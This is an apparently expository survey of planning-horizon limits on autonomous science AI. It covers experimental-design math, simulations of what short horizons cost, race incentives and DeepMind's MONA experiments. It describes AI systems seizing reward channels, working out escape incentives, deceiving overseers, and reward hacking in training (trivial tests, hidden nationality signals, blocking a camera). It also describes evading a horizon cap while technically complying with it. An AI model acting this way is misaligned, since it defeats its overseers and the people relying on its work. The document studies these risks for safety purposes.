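# Competitive Incentives to Lift Planning-Horizon Limits on Autonomous Science Systems

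## What a planning-horizon limit is and what it is meant to prevent

An autonomous science system is an AI system that chooses experiments, and sometimes runs them, with little human direction between steps. Its planning horizon is the number of future steps, or the length of future time, that it considers when choosing what to do next. A planning-horizon limit, or horizon limit, is a cap that a developer puts on this horizon for safety. Under such a cap, the system may choose the next experiment or the next few, but it may not plan and carry out a programme of fifty. The cap is based on the idea that the AI plans people fear most would take many steps, but many research programmes also take many steps.

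*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes research as a cycle. The system forms several theories that could explain the data it has, then picks an experiment whose outcome would help tell them apart. It adds the result to the data and updates how much weight it gives each theory, and the cycle repeats. A horizon limit applies to the step where the system picks the experiment.

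### Choosing an experiment

Picking requires a score. The usual one is expected information gain, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment should bring. The idea goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write it as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}\big[\log p(y\mid\theta,\xi)-\log p(y\mid\xi)\big]$$

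θ is what the scientist wants to learn, ξ is the design of the experiment and y is its outcome. The first term inside the brackets is how probable the outcome would be if a particular theory θ were true, and the second is how probable it is on average across all the theories still under consideration. If every theory predicts the same outcome, the two terms cancel and the experiment scores zero. It scores well when the theories make sharp predictions that disagree. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.

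Experiments usually come in series, so the score has to depend on the history h of designs and results so far. One-step selection, also known as greedy or myopic selection, takes the experiment with the highest immediate score:

$$\xi_{1}(h)=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \mathrm{EIG}(\xi\mid h)$$

*PASOA* (2024), a paper on adaptive design, describes this as choosing each experiment "as if it was the last one". Look-ahead over d steps adds the value of what could come afterwards:

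$$\xi_{d}(h)=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \Big\{\mathrm{EIG}(\xi\mid h)+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[V_{d-1}(h,\xi,y)\big]\Big\}$$

$V_{d-1}$ is the most information the system can expect to collect in the d − 1 experiments that follow, and $V_0$ is zero, so setting d = 1 gives the one-step rule. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) presents the full version, in which the system looks ahead to the end of its experimental budget. The paper treats greedy selection as that calculation cut off after the first term.

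An example shows where the two rules differ. A chemist wants to know whether a sample contains a certain compound, thinks it is equally likely to be present or absent, and has money for two runs. A crude test gives the right answer three times in four. There is also a precise detector, but a high reading means "present" on half of these machines and "absent" on the other half, and nobody knows which kind this one is. One run could calibrate the detector against a known sample, and the other could then test the chemist's sample.

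Calibration alone gives 0 bits, because testing a known sample provides no information about the unknown one. The reading alone also gives 0 bits, because without calibration a high reading could mean either result. The crude test gives 0.19 bits. A one-step selector therefore runs the crude test and, because calibration and the reading each still score zero, runs it again, for an average total of 0.33 bits. A two-step selector calibrates, takes the reading, and gets the full 1 bit. A larger budget doesn't help the one-step selector. The crude test always scores a little above zero, so the selector never calibrates, and it needs about ten crude tests on average to become 99 per cent sure of an answer that the detector would have given in two runs.

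Statisticians know this as the XOR problem, after the logical operation in which two facts are informative only together. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives a formal proof of the same failure in decision trees, which are models that split data on one variable at a time. The calibration run is a mild example of a constructive experiment, a step that yields no data itself but makes later experiments possible. Building an instrument such as a telescope is a stronger example.

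Planning further ahead does not always give better results in practice. Huan and Marzouk point out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of experiments, so real systems have to approximate, and *PASOA* reports that methods with a longer view are not always superior. Many systems select one step at a time because it takes less computation. They have a short horizon, but their developers have not given up anything for safety. A horizon limit has an effect only when the developer could have the system plan further ahead and chooses not to.

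More developers are getting into that position. Rainforth and colleagues describe neural networks that do the heavy computation before the experiments begin, then choose each design almost instantly. The aim is to collect as much information as possible over the whole series. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) has the same aim, on the grounds that it lets the system account for the long-term effects of each decision.

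### What a limit can restrict

The limit discussed so far caps d, the number of steps the system considers when it selects an experiment. A developer can also set a limit earlier, in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour so that it earns more of a numerical reward, and the developer must choose how much later rewards count towards each action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) counts only the reward from the immediate step and relies on an overseer to judge whether an action is good in the longer term. It also describes a version in which rewards have no influence after M steps. Ordinary discounting, by contrast, gives later rewards less and less weight but never zero. A laboratory can also cap how long the system runs, or how many experiments it completes, before a person reviews the results and decides whether it continues.

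How far ahead a system plans is separate from how much it does without human oversight. A robot laboratory can choose each experiment greedily, considering only the next result, and still run ten thousand of them unsupervised over a long weekend. Another system might plan twenty experiments ahead but need a person to sign off on each one before it runs.

If a system's training rewarded it over a whole campaign, an inspector who counted the steps in its search would underestimate how far ahead it plans. The system can pick its next experiment in one quick computation with no visible planning, because training has already shaped its choices to account for later experiments. Huan and Marzouk describe a version of this in a footnote. Their method computes only one step ahead, but it isn't greedy, because it adds an estimate of everything that comes after.

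### The safety case

Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among several ways to make AI agents (systems that act in the world to achieve goals) less dangerous. The others are limiting what the agent knows, limiting what it can do, and having a second, more trustworthy AI check its actions. They argue that an agent that can plan only over a short horizon is less able to form complex and dangerous plans, and they expect any plan to take control away from humanity to be both complex and long. Their argument is about agents in general, and they offer no experiment to support it.

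A science system could form such a plan because reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever brings the largest total future reward. That reward is a number in a computer's memory, which is part of the world the system acts on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may come to treat the sending of the reward as its goal, because no observation could disprove that interpretation. The best long-run policy for such an agent is to seize the reward channel, set it to the maximum, and make sure that nobody ever sets it back. Preventing a reset gives the agent a reason to deceive people and pursue power.

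The horizon matters because all this takes preparation, and only a long horizon leaves time to make up the reward lost while preparing. Suppose that honest work earns a system a reward of 0.5 per step. Escape takes 30 steps that earn nothing, has a 0.8 probability of success, and earns 1 per step afterward if it succeeds. Over a horizon of H steps, the expected reward is 0.5H for honest work and 0.8(H − 30) for escape, or zero for escape if H is 30 or less. The two are equal at 80 steps, and escape's advantage grows with every step beyond that. A cap of 20 steps removes the incentive completely. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for others as long as escape's expected reward per step after preparation is higher than that of honest work.

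*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) bases a design on this idea. Its agent works inside a closed room, and opening the door ends the episode and fixes the rewards. Power over the outside world is useless to the agent because it could gain that power only after its rewards were fixed. The design depends on the closed room as much as on the short episode, and a laboratory that orders reagents and drives robots is not a closed room.

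Bengio and colleagues think that even an AI that seeks only knowledge could have reason to interfere with the world. An AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable, and one that designs experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain.

Their own proposal, the Scientist AI, therefore goes further than a limit and tries to leave out goals. One component generates theories and weighs them against the data, and another uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions. For research, it would propose experiments, favouring those with higher information gain about the theories. A separate network learns to estimate that gain from imagined trials, each of which draws a candidate experiment, a theory and an outcome the theory predicts,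 then computes how much information the outcome would provide. A guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical experiments, and humans perform or simulate the rest. This is formally one-step selection, since each score covers a single experiment, and people act between the steps. But the safety argument rests on the absence of goals and doesn't require a short horizon.

The proposal has since changed. LawZero, which is developing it, still lists scientific breakthroughs among its intended uses. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a highly intelligent system that cannot hold goals of its own. The formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) covers only the part that makes predictions. If a system needs to act, separate code around the predictor handles the actions,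 with guardrails. Anyone who built an autonomous science system on the predictor would therefore still have to decide how far ahead that code may plan.

### Doubts about the benefit

A planning-horizon limit does not prevent harm that a system can do within a short plan. In the arithmetic above, if escape took no preparation instead of 30 steps, the system would gain from escaping at every horizon. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address misbehaviour that benefits the system within a single step. They advise developers to keep each step safely below the size at which the system could do unacceptable damage, but concede that this size is uncertain for strongly superhuman systems. In a laboratory the natural step is one experiment, and one experiment can produce a dangerous pathogen. The limit also depends on how a step is defined, so a developer who wanted a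 longer horizon could define a six-month campaign as a single step without breaking the rule.

The other doubt is that a system trained on short-term rewards may still behave coherently over long periods, much as language models learn to predict one word at a time yet produce coherent paragraphs. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the first does not guarantee the second. It also argues that a time limit can fail to rule out deception in several ways, even though deception seems to require giving up reward now for reward later. Farquhar and colleagues likewise claim only that their method removes one incentive for long schemes. A model that has picked up something like a character from the rest of its training may pursue such schemes anyway.

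How much this second doubt matters probably depends on how the system is built. A program that tunes reaction temperatures can get a long-term goal only from its reward, so a short reward horizon should deal with most of the worry. A science system built on a language model is trained on a great deal of text by people with ambitions, and Bengio and colleagues (2025) count imitation of humans as a separate source of unwanted goals. A cap on reward does not address goals acquired through imitation.

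A more modest case for the limit survives both doubts somewhat better. David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the basic idea is to keep AI systems to strategies that humans can understand and oversee. Long-horizon training can find strategies that nobody understands. An overseer cannot tell the brilliant ones from the harmful ones, and shortening the horizon keeps out both.

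### The alignment tax

Keeping out the brilliant strategies imposes what researchers call an alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. A horizon limit does this whichever way the developer sets it. In the chemist's case, the tax is about eight extra runs, or a question left unanswered when the money runs out. With a cap on unreviewed running time, it is the time a robot stands idle until somebody reads the results on Monday. Farquhar and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2025 posed only limited risks, so they did not recommend that developers accept the tax yet. They offered their method as preparation for much stronger systems.

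A developer that limits its AI system's planning horizon gets slower results, while the benefit, a smaller chance that an AI system escapes control, goes to everybody, including rivals that set no limit. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe companies and countries in a race that favours more autonomous systems. They note that much research goes into lengthening planning horizons because longer plans let AI do more of the work that people do now, and they see global coordination as the only way out of the race. Science adds to the pressure because credit and patents tend to go to whoever makes a discovery first, so a rival that lifts the limit needs to be only slightly faster to get them.

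Some researchers propose a legal ban on the most capable long-term planning agents, meaning AI systems that plan towards a goal over a long period. A ban would take the decision about whether to limit these systems away from developers. Without one, each company, university laboratory or funder with a limit in place has to decide whether to keep it once a competitor has dropped theirs. No study has directly tested which of them would keep the limit, or how much pressure it would take to make them drop it. The existing evidence covers how much of a disadvantage a limit creates, how competitors behave in models of a race, and what laboratories and companies have done when safety measures slowed them down.

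## What short horizons cost: proofs and simulations

How much a developer loses by limiting a system's planning horizon depends on the problem. On some problems, choosing one experiment at a time provably does almost as well as planning the whole series. On others, the loss has no upper bound. Most of the evidence comes from statisticians and computer scientists studying whether looking ahead is worth the computing time, and little of it concerns safety.

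### Where one step is enough

A short horizon costs little when experiments have diminishing returns. Suppose a team is placing sensors to monitor a stretch of land, one at a time, and some of them fail on installation. A working sensor adds a lot of coverage when there are few others and less when there are many. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, turned this idea into a condition on any series of choices in which each choice can depend on earlier results. Write ψ for the record of experiments and results so far, and Δ(e | ψ) for the value that experiment e would add on average, given that record. The condition is

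$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(e\mid\psi')\quad\text{whenever } \psi' \text{ contains everything in } \psi$$

If nothing that happens earlier in the series can make an experiment more valuable, and no experiment does harm on average, then one-step selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the expected value of the best possible plan with the same number of experiments.

The 63 per cent comes from a short argument. If all k experiments of the best plan were added to what a one-step selector had done partway through a budget of k experiments, the total would be worth at least as much as the best plan. Under diminishing returns, none of those k experiments adds more than the selector's own next choice, so that choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the selector's results and the best plan. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original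 size. That is 25 per cent for two experiments and 35 per cent for ten, and it never exceeds 1/e, about 37 per cent.

This is a worst case, and Golovin and Krause show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result for such problems in general, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently. A rival without a horizon limit might still do better on a particular problem, but that improvement isn't guaranteed.

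The chemist's problem, with the crude test and the uncalibrated detector, breaks the condition because the returns from a detector reading increased from nothing before the calibration run to a full bit after it. If the condition held, the one-step selector would be guaranteed at least 75 per cent of the possible 1 bit over two runs, but it collected only 0.33 bits.

The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply to expected information gain. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), a paper on learning what people want by asking them to rank options, points out that the guarantee covers a list of questions fixed in advance but doesn't hold when each question depends on the earlier answers. Decisions raise a similar difficulty. If a laboratory needs several observations before it will change course, the first one has no value by itself, as Krause and Guestrin (2014) note in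 *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*.

The possible loss is easier to bound when tests have no noise. If every test gives a definite answer and the aim is to find the one true theory, a one-step rule needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best plan, where p is the starting probability of the least likely theory. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) gives this as the strongest known bound. For a thousand equally likely theories, the factor is about 8. Running eight times as many tests would still be a substantial loss for a laboratory, so this kind of guarantee rules out little more than extreme losses. Simulations give a better idea of the usual loss.

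In one simulation study, the loss from a short horizon was close to zero. Tackney, Woods and Shpitser (2020), in *Nonmyopic and pseudo-nonmyopic approaches to optimal sequential design in the presence of covariates*, simulated a trial in which patients enrol one by one and each gets one of two treatments. Every patient has a trait with two possible values, and the aim is to measure the effect of treatment as precisely as possible. The team compared one-step selection with methods that also took into account the next one, two or three patients. One version of these look-ahead methods used the trait's true frequency, and the other had to estimate it. The team ran 20 simulated trials of 100 patients each.

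By the end of the trial, the median efficiency of the look-ahead designs was between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent higher than that of the one-step design, and the difference was under 1 per cent in five of the six versions. Efficiency is a ratio of variances, so a 1 per cent gain is equivalent to about one extra patient in a hundred. Tackney and colleagues judged that look-ahead brought no benefit, and one-step selection was slightly ahead while the trial had fewer than 30 patients. They then made the trait steadily more common during the trial, which should favour look-ahead, and tried a form of look-ahead that needs less computation, but again found no benefit.

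A horizon limit would barely reduce the performance of a system that only assigned patients to one of two treatments, because every patient costs the same, both treatments are always available, and assigning one patient doesn't change the options for the next.

### Tight budgets, uneven prices and imperfect models

Look-ahead helps more when an early choice affects what is worth doing later. A common example is Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of an expensive process, such as the recipe for an alloy. The standard one-step rule picks the trial with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, and it tends to keep searching near a good result even when better ones lie elsewhere.

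*BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to approximate look-ahead with little computation. The method works out the best batch of, say, six trials, as though the laboratory had to run all six at once. It then runs only one of them, adds the result to the data and works out a new batch. The trials in a good batch are spread out, so each trial the method runs complements the ones that follow.

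The team scored each method by the share of the distance it covered from the best starting result to the true optimum. On nine artificial test functions, the one-step rule averaged 0.555 and the new method, with batches of twelve, averaged 0.635. But the team had picked those nine from a set of 31 because the one-step rule did poorly on them, so the difference measures the benefit of look-ahead on hard problems and overstates it for ordinary ones. On seven more realistic problems, five from tuning machine-learning models and two from robot pushing, the one-step rule averaged 0.779 and the new method, with batches of six, averaged 0.831. More than half of that gain came from a single problem, where the score rose from 0.738 to 0.937. On one of the robot problems, the score rose from 0.730 to 0.736.

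On the artificial functions, the look-ahead method trailed at first because it was exploring, and it caught up only after using about a fifth of the budget. A laboratory that compared the two methods early in a campaign would have concluded that its horizon limit did no harm, or even helped.

Looking further ahead did not keep improving the results. On the realistic problems, batches of eight scored 0.806, worse than batches of six. Yue and Al Kontar (2020) studied the reason in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* They used rollout, which values a trial by simulating several further steps under a simple one-step rule, and proved that it does at least as well on average as that rule. But the proof leaves out errors in the statistical model of the process. Every simulated step depends on this model, which is at least slightly wrong, and the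 errors build up with each step.

In Yue and Al Kontar's experiments, the best fixed horizon was two steps. It scored 0.84 on average over five test functions, compared with 0.81 for a one-step rule of the same family, 0.81 for three steps, 0.70 for four and 0.67 for five. Choosing the horizon afresh at each stage, according to how wrong the model might be, gave the best average score, 0.87. The chosen horizon was usually short, most often two steps.

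On problems like these, a cap of two or three steps would barely reduce performance, and a cap of one step would reduce it by a few points. That makes it easier to argue that developers should accept a limit, but it may not last. Long horizons did badly because the models were poor, and a laboratory with better models could make use of longer plans. A fixed cap would then reduce performance more as the technology improved, probably at about the time when the safety reasons for the cap became more serious.

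Looking ahead is more valuable when the budget is tight. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COPEx, a planner that maps out a tree of possible designs and outcomes before each experiment. One test simulates a survey in which a participant compares two baskets of goods. Changing the baskets between questions uses up a budget, and the survey ends when the budget is gone. With a budget of 100, the one-step version gathered 5.26 units of information on average. Looking one question further raised this to 7.03, a gain of about a third. With a budget of 150, the gain was 22 per cent. Here too, looking much further ahead was less effective. Looking three questions further gave 6.36 and 6.94 units at the two budgets, which was worse than looking one further. Guo and colleagues suspect that model errors accumulated. The extra planning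 took about nine seconds of computing, so a developer who gave it up would be doing so purely for safety.

Their last test varied the budget directly. The task was to learn the shape of a function when some measurements cost more than others and each had to be close to the one before. With a budget for roughly ten measurements, longer horizons clearly gave smaller errors. With a budget for roughly twenty, one-step selection did about as well as look-ahead, because the budget affected only the last few choices. If that pattern holds more widely, a horizon limit hurts a well-funded laboratory less than a poorly funded one.

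Looking ahead can also help when experiments differ in price. In *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) give the example of clinical trials, where some drug compounds cost far more than others. A one-step rule that ignores price can spend so much early that too little money is left for the best experiment. The usual fix is to divide expected improvement by price, but this can make things worse. In one of their tuning problems, the best settings were among the most expensive, so the price-adjusted rule kept choosing cheap trials and fell behind the rule that ignored price. Looking ahead two or four steps generally beat both rules on three tuning problems and one sensor-placement problem. Lee and colleagues say they chose their two illustrative examples to show the method at its best.

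### Experiments that depend on building something first

In all of these studies, the useful experiments are available from the beginning, although a selector may choose them in a poor order or run out of money. In much of science, useful experiments become possible only after earlier work. Nobody could look at a cell before somebody built a microscope, and grinding the lens revealed nothing about cells.

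In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) study what happens when the decisive measurement needs this kind of preparation. Their constructive experiments include building instruments, calibrating assays, setting up simulators and code libraries, and obtaining access to a dataset.

In their model, a system must determine whether a hidden fact is true or false, to a set level of confidence and at the lowest cost. The two possibilities are equally likely. The system can always run a direct probe, which costs 1 and gives the right answer with probability (1 + γ)/2. When γ is near zero, this probe is little better than a coin toss. The system can also carry out a chain of builds, each requiring the one before. Completing the chain gives it access to a precise probe, which costs 1 and is always right.

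Under a horizon limit, the system scores each action only by its price and by the observations it could lead to within d steps. For a chain longer than d, Hassoon and Dredze's key lemma compares the first build with an imaginary action that costs the same and does nothing. Both lead to the same observations within d steps, so any such score must rate them equally and treat the build as an expense with no benefit. The direct probe gives a little information, so it always ranks higher. The system runs the probe, faces the same comparison, and runs the probe again. It never starts the chain, so the end of the chain never comes within its horizon.

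The theorem follows quickly. The cost of building first doesn't depend on γ, but the number of direct probes needed grows in proportion to 1/γ². A weak enough probe makes the limited system as much more expensive than the best plan as anyone likes, a hundred times or a million times. This works for every value of d. Raising the cap from 5 steps to 50 solves all the problems with short chains, but there are still problems with chains of 51 builds on which the loss has no bound. (No single problem defeats every horizon. A long enough horizon solves any given one.)

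In a variant of the model, the limited system never finishes. A second hidden fact scrambles the direct probe in the same way every time, so repeating the probe cannot bring the system to the required confidence. The precise probe is not scrambled, but the system never builds it. This result also assumes that the system does not break ties by choosing to build.

Golovin and Krause's guarantee doesn't help here because it assumes that every experiment is available from the start and that returns diminish. Returns along the chain are zero at first and then suddenly large.

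### A worked case

Take a chain of two builds that cost 3 each, a precise probe that costs 1, and a target of 95 per cent confidence. Building first costs 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. A system whose horizon is one or two steps will never do it, because the precise result arrives only at the third step. It has to rely on direct probes, and Hassoon and Dredze's proof gives the least number N that it needs on average:

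$$\mathbb{E}[N]\ \ge\ \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{\gamma\,\ln\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

Here ε is the permitted chance of error, 0.05, so the numerator is 2.65. The denominator is the average strength of the evidence from one probe.

| γ | Direct probe is right | Direct probes needed, at least | Cost of building first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% of the time | 5 | 7 |
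| 0.2 | 60% | 33 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 132 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 3,312 | 7 |

In the bottom row, the limited system uses over 470 times the resources it needs. In the top row, the limit makes no difference, because about five direct probes take fewer resources than building, and a system with no limit would run them too. Probing and building break even when a direct probe is right a little over 70 per cent of the time.

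A long chain of preparation therefore makes a horizon limit a serious handicap only if the measurements already available are poor. A laboratory with a decent assay for its question can do without a better instrument.

### The test, and how far to trust it

Hassoon and Dredze also simulated the comparison. Each simulated world was a circuit of logic gates, and the question was always about its deepest part. The outer terminals were easy to read but carried only a faint signal, of strength γ, about what was happening inside. Reading the inner parts required tools, and each tool required the one before it.

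The paper's own planner, CG-Plan, adds an estimate of the remaining cost, which consists of the cheapest set of builds the question requires and the least probing that would then be needed. It picks the action with the smallest total. With γ = 0.02, two builds at 3 each and a budget of 30, CG-Plan reached the target in all 100 worlds at an average cost of 9.2, and gave the right answer every time. One-step selection by information gain reached it in none, building nothing and spending the whole budget on probes.

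The result of 100 to 0 depends on the settings, as the worked case suggests. When the team made the trace stronger, one-step selection succeeded in 12 per cent of worlds at γ = 0.03, 84 per cent at 0.06 and all of them at 0.08. Where the answer was easy to read directly, one-step selection also used fewer resources than CG-Plan, which sometimes built unnecessary tools. In a separate run that varied the horizon, a planner with a horizon of H steps solved a chain of c builds exactly when c was smaller than H, in every combination the team tried.

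A version of the limited system that took a random action a tenth of the time eventually succeeded by probing at γ = 0.02, but at 11 to 19 times CG-Plan's cost. At γ = 0.005 it failed in every run, even with a budget of 300, and much of its building went to useless tools when the menu included them. A general-purpose search program succeeded, but it needed far more computing than CG-Plan, and steeply more for a chain of five builds.

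The version of CG-Plan that the team tested compares only immediate actions and gets all its foresight from an estimate of the remaining cost, so an inspector who counted search steps would miss that foresight. A developer could add a similar estimate to a system with a one-step cap, technically comply with the cap, and regain nearly everything it was meant to remove.

The paper uses worlds designed as worst cases, and it states that they do not establish that deep chains of preparation are common in real science. It suggests giving a method only the evidence that scientists had at the time of a known discovery, then checking whether the route to that discovery ran through builds that a one-step selector would have refused. The theorem shows that a horizon limit can be ruinous, but how often it would be remains unknown until someone runs this test.

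There are other reasons to think the model's results are exaggerated. Building a tool in the model provides no information about the question, whereas people who build real instruments often learn something along the way. CG-Plan also receives a complete and correct map of which tool unlocks which measurement. Researchers rarely have one, and a long-horizon system with a wrong map could waste a lot of money on useless tools.

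### Letting people choose the instruments

A laboratory could keep the horizon limit and have people decide what to build. In the worked case, this removes the whole loss. A person orders the two builds, which makes the precise probe available. That probe is worth a full bit, against 0.0003 bits for the weak direct probe, so even a one-step selector picks it immediately. The builds take 6 and the probe takes 1, for a total of 7, the same as the best plan.

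People would have to do only part of the building. A planner with a horizon of H steps finishes the chain by itself once fewer than H builds remain, so with a chain of ten and a horizon of four, people would need to handle only the first seven. They could also leave the building to the system and change how it scores actions. The theorem covers only scores that depend on observations within the horizon, so it wouldn't apply to a system that got credit from a human overseer for building a useful tool. Farquhar and colleagues' training method allows such credit, because an overseer judges whether each step is good in the longer term.

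Humans would then supply the foresight, which is the purpose of the limit, but human planning is slow. Suppose each decision to build adds 3 in meetings and waiting, as much as the build itself. The total in the worked case rises from 7 to 13, which is far below 3,312 but still nearly twice the total for a rival whose system chose its own tools. Human planning therefore removes most of the disadvantage, but in a race, what remains may be enough to make a laboratory reconsider its limit.

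It also works only if people know what to build. They usually have a good idea for large instruments such as telescopes and particle accelerators, and they would make those decisions anyway because the projects need funding, sites and years of committee work. A cap on the AI system's horizon doesn't interfere with that process. But a system that writes its own analysis code, calibrates its own assays and assembles its own datasets might take dozens of small constructive steps in a day, and a person who had to think of each one, or even just approve it, would hold everything up. People under that pressure would probably start asking an AI system what to build next, so the machine would again be making the long-range plan, even though people would still have the final say.

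### Which fields would feel the most pressure

Pressure to lift horizon limits should be weakest where measurements are good, cost about the same and are always available. Assigning patients to treatments is one example, and screening a fixed library of compounds with a standard assay is probably another. A laboratory doing such work could accept a one-step cap with little loss.

Materials research, drug development and environmental surveys often combine tight budgets with experiments that vary widely in price. The simulations suggest that losses in these fields range from a few per cent to about a quarter, and that a horizon of two or three steps would recover most of them. Laboratories would therefore have good reason to ask for a slightly longer limit, but much less reason to ask for its removal, at least until their models are good enough for longer plans to improve results.

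The pressure to lift horizon limits would be strongest where existing measurements provide little evidence about the question and the system could build the missing tools itself. Software-based fields fit this description best, because a simulator or data pipeline serves as an instrument there and takes hours to build. Laboratory biology comes close when progress depends on a series of new assays, each of which requires the previous one. In such fields, a one-step system could keep collecting weak evidence indefinitely. Human planners could prevent that, but the laboratory would have to wait for them whenever it needed a new tool, a delay that a competitor without a limit would avoid.

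## What short horizons cost: training experiments with AI agents

The programs in those simulations use a formula to choose each experiment, so a developer can shorten the horizon by changing a number. A science system built on a language model learns its behavior in training, so the developer has to impose the limit then. Google DeepMind's method for this is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Farquhar and colleagues tested it on three tasks in which long-horizon training teaches an agent to cheat. In two of the three, the short-horizon agent scored worse on the developer's own measure but did the intended task better.

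### How MONA works

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. In state $s_i$, it steers the agent towards the action a with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward for a step, T is the last step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the whole sum with one number from an overseer:

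$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or a hand-written rule, but it has to judge the action without seeing how it turns out.

During training, the agent works through a task and the overseer scores each step. Software then splits the record into single steps, treats each one as a complete task, and adjusts the agent in the usual way to make high-scoring steps more likely. So a success at step nine adds nothing to the score of step three. The agent can still learn to take preparatory steps, as long as the overseer can see what they are for.

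Suppose an agent could block a sensor at step three and collect undeserved reward at step nine. Ordinary training passes some of that reward back to step three, so the agent learns to block the sensor even if nobody notices. Under MONA, the training signal for blocking the sensor is only the immediate reward plus the overseer's rating of that action. An overseer who sees no point in touching the sensor will rate the action low, even without realizing that it is part of a cheat.

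Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with a cause-and-effect diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary training, every later state and reward lies on such a path, but with MONA, only the immediate result, its reward and the overseer's approval do. Because approval still counts, the agent still gains by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

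### Three tasks

In each task, the team gave both methods the same feedback and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The first agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, which solved programming problems in two steps. First, it wrote ten tests for a problem, which another copy of the model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then it wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of those tests the program passed. Its instructions were to be a bad programmer, because Flash was already so good at these problems that training would have left little room for improvement.

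After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. That earned a high reward, but the agent did badly on good tests that it never saw. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less reward on average but did better on the hidden tests.

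The loan task also used Flash and had two steps. The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The team had built the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without mentioning nationality, because it had learned to signal it through tone. Given a Welsh and an English applicant with identical finances, it described the Welsh applicant's debts as very low and warned that the English applicant had very little money to spare. When the team swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 70 per cent with or without the swap.

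In this task, the short horizon lowered accuracy by 30 points because the agent obeyed a rule that the ordinary agent broke. A lender who cared only about repayment would count that as a loss.

The last task did not use a language model. An agent on a four-by-four grid with two boxes had up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the intended result was one box. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then put both in the hole. If honest play took 10 steps and cheating took 20 (invented numbers), the measured scores would be 0.90 and 1.80. The team's true score takes away a point for the second box instead of adding one, so the true scores would be 0.90 and −0.20. A developer who saw only the measured scores would conclude that the short horizon had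 halved performance.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from data the original team released for a neural-network version of this task. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. After training with MONA, it cheated 0 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

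Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid from 1 step to 50. Cheating began once the horizon was long enough to cover both blocking the camera and the payoff. When the approval contained errors, a one-step agent often failed at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon made up for the overseer's mistakes. In the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner said that with noisy approval, a horizon of something like 5 to 15 steps still gave good behaviour. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the safe range extended further. Outside a toy world, though, nobody knows how long the shortest cheat is, so a developer would have to base the horizon on a low guess.

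### How much of the cost is real

A short horizon takes away some reward that the agent should never have had. Heath suggests that an automated laboratory rewarded for publishable results might learn to collect data selectively, stop an experiment when the results happened to look good, or change the hypothesis to fit the data. If MONA prevented this, the laboratory would report fewer discoveries, and the missing ones would mostly be false. Anyone who compared it with a rival by counting discoveries would still see a disadvantage.

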